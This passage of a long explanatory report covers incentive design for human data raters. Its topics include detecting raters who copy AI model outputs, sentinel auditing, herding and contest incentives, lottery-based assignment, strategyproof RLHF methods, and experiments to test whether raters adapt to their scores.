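Copying is rarely as exact as in the example, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice and raters may use different models. Zhang and colleagues proved one result under strong assumptions and another under a weaker assumption.

The strong assumptions are that a copier's answer adds almost no information about the truth, or about what another copier will say, once the requester knows its own model's answer. If both hold, honest work scores at least as well as any other strategy, apart from a small error. Those other strategies include forming a judgement and then combining it with a model's answer.

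The weaker assumption is that, after the requester allows for its own model's answer, two honest raters are still more strongly correlated with each other than a copier is with an honest rater or another copier. If this holds, honest work beats what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which the rater judges some items properly and copies or guesses on the rest. Most low-effort copying probably looks like this.

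They checked these assumptions on two collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 preference comparisons on a five-point scale, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Five models then answered the same questions three times each, to stand in for two copiers and the requester.

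The strong assumptions failed because answers remained correlated after the adjustment, even when they all came from the same model. The weaker assumption held when the requester used the same model as the copier, except for pairs of GPT-4 copiers on the preference data. Their remaining correlation was 0.256, compared with 0.225 between two human raters. In a pool full of GPT-4 copiers, copying could therefore still have been rewarded more than honest work.

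A requester also has to guess which models raters use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a rater's score separately for each likely model and keeping the lowest. An honest rater should score reasonably well against every model, while a copier should score badly against at least one.

### How well it finds copiers

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues treated the original labels as honest and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth copied a model, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth gave the most common label on 90 percent of items. The researchers then compared the detection methods by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

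On the preference data with GPT-4 copiers, the adjusted score had an AUC of 0.85, while the four other methods ranged from 0.65 to 0.70. In the worst tenth of the simulated pools, the adjusted score's AUC was at most 0.77. The other methods scored 0.45 or lower in their worst tenth, so they tended to rank cheaters above honest raters.

The advantage depended heavily on which model the cheaters copied.

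| Model copied (preference data) | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Adjusted for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With the four weaker models, Dawid–Skene estimation did as well or better without any adjustment, probably because those models often disagreed with people, which made their copiers easy to detect. GPT-4's answers were closer to human ones, so its copiers were harder to detect. All five models are now old, and current models are likely to be closer to GPT-4 in this respect than to the small Gemma or Phi models. On the social media comments with GPT-4 copiers, the adjusted score beat correlated agreement by only 0.01 or 0.02.

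GPT-4 on preference data is also where the weaker assumption failed. Detection may still have worked because copiers made up at most a fifth of the pool, so the method compared them mostly with other kinds of raters.

An AUC of 0.85 isn't high enough to justify dismissing people automatically. Suppose 10 of 100 raters copy, and the scores of honest raters and copiers follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flags 5 percent of honest raters would catch about 43 percent of copiers. The platform would flag four or five honest raters along with about four copiers. It would do better to use the score to decide whose work to check by hand.

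The simulation can't show how real raters would respond, because its cheaters followed fixed rules and never reacted to the score. Some of the raters treated as honest may also have been cheating. Requesters don't need to run a model on every item, since sampling half of them was enough to beat correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested.

### Why accuracy pay fails when the model is good

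Some platforms openly show raters a model's suggestion and ask them to correct it. Copying then means accepting the suggestion without checking it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study how to pay raters in this situation. The paradox is that as the model improves, a requester who pays for accuracy has to pay more and more to keep raters making any effort. They build on Bastani and Cachon (2025), who called a narrower version the human–AI contracting paradox.

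Let p be the chance that the model's suggestion is wrong, and q the chance that the rater catches a mistake, which rises with effort. The final label is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q)

A rater who copies every answer is right whenever the model is, so checking can improve accuracy by at most p, the model's error rate. Suppose that careful checking catches every mistake and takes three minutes, worth 75 cents to the rater as in the earlier example. If the platform pays R for each correct label, checking adds pR to the rater's expected pay, so it is worthwhile only if pR is more than 75 cents.

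| How often the model is wrong | Pay per correct label needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | $3.75 |
| 5% | $15 |
| 1% | $75 |

The requester would owe this amount on nearly every item, including all those on which the rater changed nothing.

Yin and colleagues prove that if raters don't mind risk, any rule that pays in proportion to accuracy requires an expected payment that grows at least as fast as 1/p as p shrinks. They also study rules that depend only on which labels are correct and pay more when more of them are. These include ordinary gold questions, threshold bonuses and, in their model, agreement checks. The required payment still grows without limit under these rules, but the lower bound they prove for raters who don't mind risk grows only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p.

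The second proof assumes that a single payment rule must work at every error rate. A requester could avoid much of the cost by revising the rule as the model improves, so that it pays only for accuracy beyond the model's own. The requester would have to judge each rater over enough items for the model to make several mistakes, which means several hundred items if the model is wrong 1 percent of the time.

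### Auditing with the model's mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel auditing, in which the requester makes the tool suggest a wrong answer on some items and pays a bonus if the rater corrects it. The requester already knows the right answer to these items, called sentinels, and each item has a fixed chance of becoming one. A sentinel is a kind of gold question that a rater can't pass by accepting the suggestion.

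The incentive to check now depends on how common sentinels are, not on how often the model is wrong. If 5 percent of items are sentinels and checking costs the rater 75 cents, a bonus of just over $15 for each correctly labeled sentinel makes checking worthwhile. The bonus averages about 75 cents an item, however accurate the model is. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, creating the same incentive by paying for every correct label would cost about a hundred times as much.

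In general, the rater works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it adds to the expected bonus:

chance of a sentinel × value of the bonus × extra chance of catching the mistake = extra cost of effort

Like other gold questions, sentinels fail if raters can reliably pick them out. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them realistic. The requester can alter correct suggestions, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the model's own. It can also reuse mistakes that the model made and people later corrected, which look natural but are limited in number.

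Raters who suspect but don't know which items are sentinels still have some reason to check the rest. When Yin and colleagues reduced the perceived chance that an ordinary item was a sentinel by a fifth, the scheme did slightly worse but still beat the alternatives.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme by estimating statistics from two real datasets, combining it with a method for choosing which items to send to people. For the same precision, the scheme cost about 80 percent less than the comparison methods on a survey about post-election messages, and about 70 percent less on protein data. But the raters were simulated, and their effort followed the formula. In a further test, the simulated raters responded only 25 to 75 percent as strongly as the requester expected, and the scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. Real people are less predictable, as the many null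 results for small bonuses suggest, and Yin and colleagues have not yet tested these sentinels on human raters.

The requester can't plant mistakes in a chatbot's answers when raters consult it secretly. Yin and colleagues suggest instead adding items that models are known to get wrong, although this makes the mix of items less representative. These items are easy to include in an ordinary gold test. If the test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a rater who copies every answer from a model will fail if the model gets five wrong. The requester should first confirm that careful raters get those five right, since questions that are hard for models may also be hard for people. Such questions will also become harder to find as models improve.

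### When a copied label is a better label

If the model is more accurate than the rater, copying it improves that rater's labels. In Veselovsky and colleagues' follow-up, summaries classified as model-written kept 40 percent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for those classified as human-written. People who don't copy don't always work carefully either. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. It had to exclude 23 of its 41 crowd workers for inattention and poor work, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93.

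Even so, a buyer who wants a model's label can run the model directly, usually for less than a rater costs. When raters secretly copy a model, the buyer pays for several independent opinions but gets the same one repeated. Suppose honest raters are 80 percent accurate, a model is 90 percent accurate, and their errors are all independent.

| What the buyer combines | Accuracy of the final label |
|---|---|
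| Three honest raters, by majority | 90% |
| Three raters who all copy the model | 90% |
| Three honest raters plus the model, weighted by accuracy | 94% |

Honest raters remain useful even when each is less accurate than the model, because they sometimes catch mistakes that raters who copy its answers would repeat.

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 415 Mechanical Turk workers, who in 2023 labelled 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The best way of combining the workers' labels was 81.5 percent accurate, and GPT-4 alone was 83.6 percent accurate. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5 percent, because workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. Only two of the eight methods for combining labels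 beat GPT-4 alone. Had the workers copied GPT-4, the combined labels would have been no more accurate than GPT-4's alone. A newer model might leave people less to add on a task like this.

Even a more accurate model can't replace human raters when a company wants to know which answers people prefer. A label copied from the model may look sensible, but it doesn't report the rater's own preference. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, particularly when they described social groups. Copying would therefore tend to hide minority views, as herding does, and a buyer might mistake the result for consensus.

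Human judgement also matters when the labels will train or test a model. Suppose a chatbot overrates long, confident answers and raters copy its choices. A reward model trained on those labels will learn to overrate such answers too, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the problem.

Using a model isn't always copying, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. A rater might use a chatbot to find out when a treaty was signed, verify the date, and then decide which answer is more helpful. For such a task, a platform could provide an approved tool for the factual part and audit that part with sentinels, then ask separately for the preference and tell raters to decide it without a model. Raters would then know which kind of help is acceptable, and the buyer would know which labels a model had influenced.

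## Turning scores into assignments

A score that encourages honesty when a platform uses it to set pay can encourage exaggeration when the platform uses it to choose raters. Raters paid by score want a high average, but raters competing for a place will accept a lower average for a better chance of finishing above the others.

### Ten raters and one place

Under a proper scoring rule, a rater's expected score is highest when they report the probability they believe. Under the quadratic rule, the usual example, a rater who reports probability y that answer A is right scores 1 − (1 − y)² if A is right and 1 − y² if A is wrong.

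Suppose ten raters all believe that A is right with probability 0.7. If the platform pays in proportion to the score, each does best by reporting 0.7. The incentives change if the platform instead gives the highest scorer a single place on a better project and settles ties at random. The table shows how one rater fares when the other nine report 0.7.

| Report | Average score | Chance of winning the place |
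|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.79 | 10% |
| 1.0 (certain that A is right) | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0 (certain that A is wrong) | 0.30 | 30% |

A rater who reports 1.0 beats everybody whenever A is right. Even reporting 0, which contradicts the rater's own view, triples the chance of winning.

The others can work this out too. If all ten report 1.0, they tie again, and any one of them could do better by switching to 0. The raters are in equilibrium when seven report 1.0 and three report 0. Each then has a 10 percent chance, and anyone who switches lowers their own chance. The platform therefore receives sharply different reports even though all ten raters agree completely.

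The average report is still 0.7 here, so buyers who use only the average are unaffected. But the individual reports mislead buyers who want to know how sure each rater is or how much raters disagree.

The same thing can happen when raters only click A or B. If all ten click A, they tie, but a rater who clicks B instead has a 30 percent chance of winning outright. In practice, raters differ in skill and seldom tie, so a rater gains most from answering differently when rivals' scores are close and few items count toward the score.

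People do play contests this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### When reputation favours the expected answer

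Contests reward standing out, but a rater who wants a reviewer to think well of them may have an incentive to conform. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied the general problem of experts who face no direct penalty for a false report but care how able they seem.

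A small example shows how this can affect raters. A reviewer thinks A is right on 80 percent of items like this one. Half of the raters are 90 percent accurate, and the other half guess. Nobody, including the raters, knows who is in which half. One rater examines the answers and finds that B looks better.

Since an average rater is right 70 percent of the time, the chance that B is better is only 37 percent. When the reviewer eventually learns which is better, they will put the chance that the rater is good at 64 percent if the rater's label was right and 17 percent if it was wrong. The rater can therefore expect the reviewer to put that chance, on average, at 47 percent after a label of A and 34 percent after a label of B.

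Marking A is a sensible guess about the truth, but it doesn't record what the rater saw. If three raters independently find B better, their combined evidence makes B 76 percent likely to be right. Each still has the same reason to mark A, so the buyer receives three labels for A, which is probably wrong. Asking raters what they saw in the answers, such as a wrong date, would preserve more of this information than asking which answer is probably right.

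Scharfstein and Stein argued that this kind of herding requires able people to have similar information, so that agreeing with others looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment on their paper that the model produces herding without that condition, except in degenerate cases. But *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which compares award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability, concludes that experts herd more when their information is highly correlated and less when they already have a high reputation. A platform might therefore see more herding among new raters than among established ones.

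In a laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, evaluators judged reporters by comparing their reports with what happened. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. In the example above, a reviewer who considered A and B equally likely would give the rater no reason to hide a finding in favour of B.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers both pressures in one framework, in which forecasters herd when they care about reputation and exaggerate when they compete in a contest. A rating platform can create both pressures at once if reviewers grade the work and only the top few raters get the best projects. Agreement among its raters could then rise or fall, depending on which pressure is stronger.

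### Choosing by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice only if it picks the winner partly by chance. A contest without chance has a limited number of possible results, while a rater can report any probability between 0 and 1, so some false reports must do exactly as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With n raters and scores between 0 and 1, each rater's chance of winning is

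1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A rater's chance of winning the assignment rises linearly with their own score, so anything that raises their expected score also raises that chance. In the ten-rater example, each rater has a 10 percent chance if all report honestly. If one reports 1.0 instead, that rater's chance falls to 9.1 percent.

However, the lottery often picks someone other than the best rater. With n raters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 20 percent with ten raters. An expert who always knows the right answer would win only 12.5 percent of the time against nine people who always report 0.5.

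A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each item and gives the place to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of items grows, the most accurate rater becomes almost certain to win. Raters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they believe that the results on different items are independent. But the expert in the last example would need roughly 1,200 items to have a 90 percent chance of winning. If everyone stayed honest, choosing the top scorer would find the expert after one item.

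A company filling one long contract may find this too wasteful. A fresh draw for each batch makes more sense for a platform that hands out hundreds of small batches, because luck evens out and better raters consistently receive more work. Either one needs gold questions, because it has to know the right answers to the items it scores.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

A platform can keep all its raters and give the accurate ones more weight in the final label, but raters may then misreport to increase their weight. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives an example in which a system reduces each expert's weight in proportion to the distance between the report and the outcome. One expert is certain that an event will happen, and the other, who puts its probability at 0.49, expects to lose the least weight by reporting 0. The average of their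 beliefs is 0.745, but the system receives one report of 1 and one of 0 and has to break a tie.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that penalising the squared distance removes this incentive if experts care about their raw weight. But a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that an expert who wants a larger share can still gain by misreporting under this penalty.

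To see why, suppose ten experts have equal weights. Nine report 0, and the tenth believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other nine lose weight, so each unit of weight the tenth expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The tenth expert therefore benefits from reporting a probability above 0.5, which means losing less weight if the event happens and more if it doesn't. If the largest possible penalty is half of an expert's weight, the best report is about 0.62, which raises the tenth expert's expected share only from 12.57 percent to 12.66 percent.

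Freeman and colleagues' remedy is to update the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

Here η sets how fast shares change, and the loss is a penalty such as the squared distance. An expert's new share is linear in their own loss, so an expert who wants the largest possible share in the next round reports honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) also uses linear updates to keep experts truthful.

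The rule sacrifices little accuracy. Researchers measure such systems by regret, the system's total loss minus that of the expert who turns out to be best. Freeman and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than 2√(T ln K), for T rounds and K experts, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also tested the rule on forecasts of all 267 games in an American football season, where it did about as well as a similar standard method that doesn't guarantee honesty. Both methods used the same forecasts, so the test didn't measure whether the new rule would make people more honest.

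Raters also care about work beyond the next round, and Freeman and colleagues' rule isn't perfectly truthful for them, though the gains from lying were very small in the examples. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) adapts I-ELF into the first rule that is exactly truthful for such experts and still has vanishing average regret. Its regret bound grows roughly with √(TN), where N is the number of experts. With 100 experts, √(TN) is nearly five times √(T ln N), ignoring constants and a further logarithmic term. Unless the stakes are very high, Freeman and colleagues' simpler rule is probably the better choice.

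### Comparing the ways to assign work

A pass mark gives raters very uneven incentives. The table compares a pass mark of 16 on a test of 20 gold questions with a lottery in which a rater's chance of a place equals the share of questions they answer correctly. In this example, a place is worth $400 in future work.

| Rater's accuracy | Chance that one answer decides whether they pass | Value of one right answer under the pass mark | Value under the lottery |
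|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | $3 | $20 |
| 75% | 20% | $81 | $20 |
| 85% | 17% | $69 | $20 |
| 95% | 1% | $4 | $20 |

The lottery gives everybody the same moderate reason to take care.

Raters still have the best chance of passing a test of two-way gold questions if they answer honestly. But when they report confidence, a pass mark can lead them to understate or overstate it, depending on the score they still need. For example, a rater with one question left might believe that A is right with probability 0.7. If they need a quadratic score of at least 0.70 on that question, reporting 0.7 passes 70 percent of the time, while reporting 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75 and a pass. If they need 0.95, reporting 0.7 always fails, while reporting 1.0 passes 70 percent of the time.

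| Way of assigning work | Incentive near a cut-off | Incentive far from one | Effect on raters who take hard or contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Very strong | Almost none | They may lose all their work |
| Tiers | Strong at each boundary, though each step is worth less | Weak in the middle of a tier | They may drop a tier but keep some work |
| Ranking for a few places | Strong, and it can pay to differ from close rivals | Weak for clear leaders and for raters far behind | They lose places to raters with easier items |
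| Lottery based on relative scores | Moderate | The same | Fair on hard items if everyone answers the same ones |
| Continuous weights | Moderate, with no cut-off | Fades as a rater's weight nears zero | They lose influence gradually if others outscore them |

Splitting a $400 prize into four $100 steps gives raters less incentive to cross each boundary, but puts more raters near one. Changing access gradually is usually safer than using a single prize or tiers, because one unlucky answer then has little effect.

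Hard items need separate treatment. A rater who is right on 95 percent of easy items and 75 percent of hard ones would pass the test 99.7 percent of the time on easy items and 41 percent of the time on hard ones. Anyone allowed to choose would avoid the hard items, which are often the ones where a buyer most needs a good rater. ELF and the rule from Freeman and colleagues both compare raters on the same items, so a question everyone finds difficult doesn't count against those who attempt it. A platform that uses a pass mark can get some of the same protection by setting a separate mark for each kind of task.

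If a score rewards herding, changing how it determines assignments won't fix the problem. A lottery or a continuous weight makes switching to the majority answer less valuable than it would be at a cut-off, but raters in the minority still gain by switching.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters may care about what the model learns as well as about getting work. If a company averages its raters' scores, these raters can gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose five people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Four of them give an average of 5, and the fifth thinks it deserves 7. An honest rating from the fifth brings the overall average to 5.4, but a rating of 10 brings it to 6, which is closer to the 7 that rater wanted.

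Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose to discourage this by adjusting weights over time. Each week, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the company trains the model on a weighted average of their reports. It then finds out from customers' experience which answer was better, and updates each rater's weight:

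new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

With 100 raters and 100 weeks, the formula sets α at about 0.2. By the final week, a rater with an average squared error of 0.1 has about 65 times the weight of one with an average of 0.3.

Hao and Duan prove that equal weights can produce regret that grows in proportion to the number of weeks, T, because the company never learns whom to trust. Under their rule, regret grows in proportion to √T, so running the system four times as long doubles the total regret and halves the weekly average.

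The proof that raters will be honest assumes they want to maximise their total raw weight. Freeman and colleagues' example shows that wanting a larger share can lead to different behaviour. A rater who wants to change the model might also answer honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on the few topics they care about. Customers don't reveal a correct answer to every comparison, particularly when they disagree with one another. Hao and Duan tested the rule only on simulated raters with randomly generated preferences.

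*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters care about the finished model itself. Each rater puts their own weight on features of an answer, such as brevity or politeness, and the company wants the model that gives raters the highest average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting.

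Two recent methods for combining diverse preferences have been shown not to be strategyproof. Under one of them, a single strategic rater can do harm limited only by how large the rewards can be. In the example behind this result, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

Insisting on a strategyproof method can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best possible model, so with ten raters it might deliver only a tenth of the achievable satisfaction. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem about voting. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, even though all the others may want the opposite, or choose between two fixed options, which may both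 be nearly worthless to everyone.

These are worst cases, not estimates of what one rater could do to a commercial model. They matter most when a few specialists supply all the labels on a topic.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses a median because exaggeration moves it much less than it moves an average. If five raters value brevity at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the average and the median are 1. If the last rater claims 30, the average rises to 6.4, but the median stays at 1.

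The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons. The fitted values are maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), meaning the values that make the rater's choices most probable.
2. Draw a region of uncertainty around each estimate, because a limited number of comparisons can't pin down anyone's preferences exactly.
3. For every combination of values within those regions, take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
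4. Judge each possible model by the lowest average reward that any of these medians would give it.
5. Choose the model for which this lowest reward is highest.

The pessimism in step 4 stops the method from choosing a model that looks good only because the data say little about it.

The most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The loss in average satisfaction has one part that grows with √(d/k) and another that grows with k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks the first part by bringing the median closer to the average, but each rater must then label more to keep the second part from growing. If the number of raters doubles, each needs four times as many comparisons.

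The guarantee also requires each rater's comparisons to cover the full range of things the model might do. Routing makes this hard to meet, since a doctor who sees only medical questions reveals little about their other preferences. The guarantee also assumes that the company can adjust every feature of the model independently, which may not be possible in real models if, for example, fuller answers are also longer. Finally, the rewards have to be weighted sums of features that the company already knows.

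A median can also hide a minority's strong feelings. If four of ten raters care deeply about avoiding a certain insult and the other six are indifferent, the median concern is zero. The method stops those four from exaggerating, but it also gives their concern no weight when it is sincere.

Hao and Duan reach a different conclusion about medians from Kleine Buening and colleagues because the two models assume raters have different motives. In Hao and Duan's model, raters want the platform to pick their report, so they all move towards a common point. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters want a result close to their own preferences, and a median gives them little reason to lie. A company has to judge which motive its raters have before it relies on either result.

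### When the pool changes but the answers don't

Routing can change the labels even if every rater keeps answering honestly. For example, in a pool of 100 raters, 80 might hold the minority view on 20 percent of items and the other 20 on 30 percent. If the platform keeps only raters who match their peers on at least 70 of 100 comparisons, about 30 of the first group and one of the second would remain, based on the pass rates worked out earlier for agreement scores. The second group's share of the pool would fall from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

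When scores decide assignments, a pool's answers can change through selection, because some raters leave, or through adaptation, because the same raters start answering differently. A manager who looks only at the pool's average can't tell the two apart. Adaptation shows up as changes over time in the answers of raters who stay, and selection as differences between them and the raters who leave. A fairer score would reduce both, but retraining the remaining raters can't bring back the views of those who left.

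In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much filtering can change labels. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 US-based raters scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They calculated each rater's inconsistency score by dividing the variation in the rater's scores among prompts on the same theme by the variation expected in random groups of that rater's prompts.

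The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore make the remaining pool stricter as well as more consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering flipped the label on 18.6 percent of prompts. According to their appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6 percent seems to combine the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. If so, dropping the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11 percent of the labels, which is still a lot for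 a step that many buyers would regard as routine cleaning.

The stricter labels aren't necessarily better. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how dangerous they are, so a rater who gives 20 to a mild question about weapons and 90 to a request for bomb instructions may look inconsistent despite judging both well. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

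Stronger evidence of inconsistency comes from people who rated exactly the same exchange more than once. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 concerned content on which nobody would have a real preference. A platform that dropped raters for such differences might be removing them for inconsistent scores on greetings and similar content.

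Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained little of the difference in raters' consistency. A filter like theirs could therefore leave a pool with much the same demographic mix but noticeably different opinions, so checking who remains may not reveal the change. To detect it, a platform needs to compare how the raters it kept and the raters it dropped labelled the same items.

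It can keep making that comparison if it assigns some work at random. Freeman and colleagues include random assignments in their rule for systems that see only the chosen expert's report, because such a system would otherwise stop learning about experts with low weights. With 100 experts, their formula assigns about 23 percent of the work at random when there are 10,000 rounds and about 5 percent when there are a million. Random assignments also give raters a way to recover from an unlucky start.

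## Testing whether raters are adapting to their scores

A company can start by comparing labels it already holds from before and after a change in its scoring rule. If the comparison suggests that raters are adapting, it can switch scoring off for some blocks of work. The most expensive test is to randomise which raters know the rule and which raters' assignments depend on it.

Overall accuracy can't show why answers changed, so the company should mix in disguised items with known answers, including some that most people get wrong and some that popular chatbots get wrong. It should also keep a few test questions that raters can easily recognise, such as ones reused for months, and compare the results with those from disguised questions of similar difficulty.

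| What raters are doing after a new score begins | Errors where the popular answer is wrong | Errors where chatbots are wrong | Recognisable and disguised test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Rise | Change little | Gap changes little |
| Copying a chatbot | Fall if the chatbot is right | Rise, and match the chatbot's errors | Gap changes little |
| Saving care for test questions | Rise | Rise, without matching any chatbot | Gap widens |
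| Learning, or following clearer instructions | Fall | Fall | Both improve |
| Getting tired | Rise late in a session | Rise late in a session | Both get worse |

### Before and after a rule change

In the cheapest test, the company randomly splits a batch of items and sends out half before the change and half after, so both periods have the same mix of items. It then compares the answers of raters who worked in both periods, and looks separately at those who left or joined, to distinguish adaptation from selection.

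It also helps to know how much raters drift when the rules stay the same. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers who each did at least 100 image-labelling tasks over several months. When workers checked other people's answers, their average agreement with the majority rose from 88.1 to 89.0 percent, while the time per item fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Faster work is therefore weak evidence of copying, because practice alone can produce it. Individual workers' scores moved by about 3 percentage points on average, in either direction, so a change of that size in one rater is weak evidence of adaptation.

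Those workers showed no real sign of long-term fatigue, but they could stop whenever they liked. Raters with hourly targets may not be able to, so the company should compare answers from the same point in a session. It should also keep the instructions fixed during the test. If it has to clarify a rule, it can leave the affected items out of the comparison.

Introducing the new score to teams in different weeks, in random order, makes the test much stronger with little extra effort. An effect of the score should appear when each team's own scoring begins, whereas a new chatbot or a change in the client's requirements would affect every team on the same date. The shift towards the majority on Community Notes is hard to interpret partly because scoring was not staggered in this way.

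### When strain changes what raters prefer

Labels can also drift because the work affects raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is the main alternative to adaptation as an explanation for gradual drift, because many raters under the same conditions could shift in the same direction, and their agreement might rise as it would if they were herding.

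In one illustration, raters make 20 percent of the labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of labels favoring that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent. Hiring more raters who work under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

Under the framework, such drift should grow with exposure and be strongest on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, while answers to neutral questions stay much the same. Herding should affect contested items on any topic and begin when raters learn that agreement counts. A company can check for strain by comparing labels with the share of distressing prompts each rater has recently seen, the length of the session and the time since the last break. If the drift disappears after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the guidelines, strain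 is a less likely explanation.

All of this is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and their planned pilot study would examine the answers of trained models, which can't show why raters preferred what they did.

### Switching scoring off

In a more direct test, each rater does some blocks of work that count towards their score and some that don't. The company tells raters before each block whether it counts, keeps the pay and instructions the same, and randomises the order. Learning and fatigue then affect both kinds of block about equally. Strain built up over weeks should also affect both, even if fear of a bad score helped cause it.

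If raters have been herding, they should give more minority answers in the unscored blocks and make fewer errors on items where the popular answer is wrong. If they have been taking more care on test questions, the gap between recognisable and disguised questions should shrink, because recognising a test no longer helps their scores. Raters who copy a chatbot to protect their scores should copy less, but those who copy to save time may copy as much or more, so an unchanged rate of copying doesn't show that raters are working independently.

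Announcing that a block is unscored can affect the result. Some raters may take "unscored" to mean that nobody will use the labels, and work less carefully than they would if the company had never scored them. Others may not believe the promise, or may keep habits they formed while being scored. The company can reduce these problems by explaining that the labels still matter, leaving the first few items of each block out of the analysis, and asking raters afterwards whether they believed the announcement. It must also keep its promise, because raters will stop believing the announcements if anyone loses work over an answer from an unscored block.

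### How many items the test needs

Suppose raters are 85 percent accurate when scoring is on, and the company wants to know whether accuracy falls to 80 percent when it is off. It accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If every answer is independent, the number of known-answer items needed in each condition is

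(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two risks. The terms in the second bracket measure how much single right-or-wrong answers vary. The company therefore needs about 1,800 answers in total. With only 300 in each condition, it would miss the fall nearly two times in three, so finding no fall in such a small test is weak evidence that there isn't one.

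Answers from the same rater aren't independent. If 18 people supply 50 answers each, a few unusually good or bad raters can move the average. When different people work in each condition, the required number of items is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

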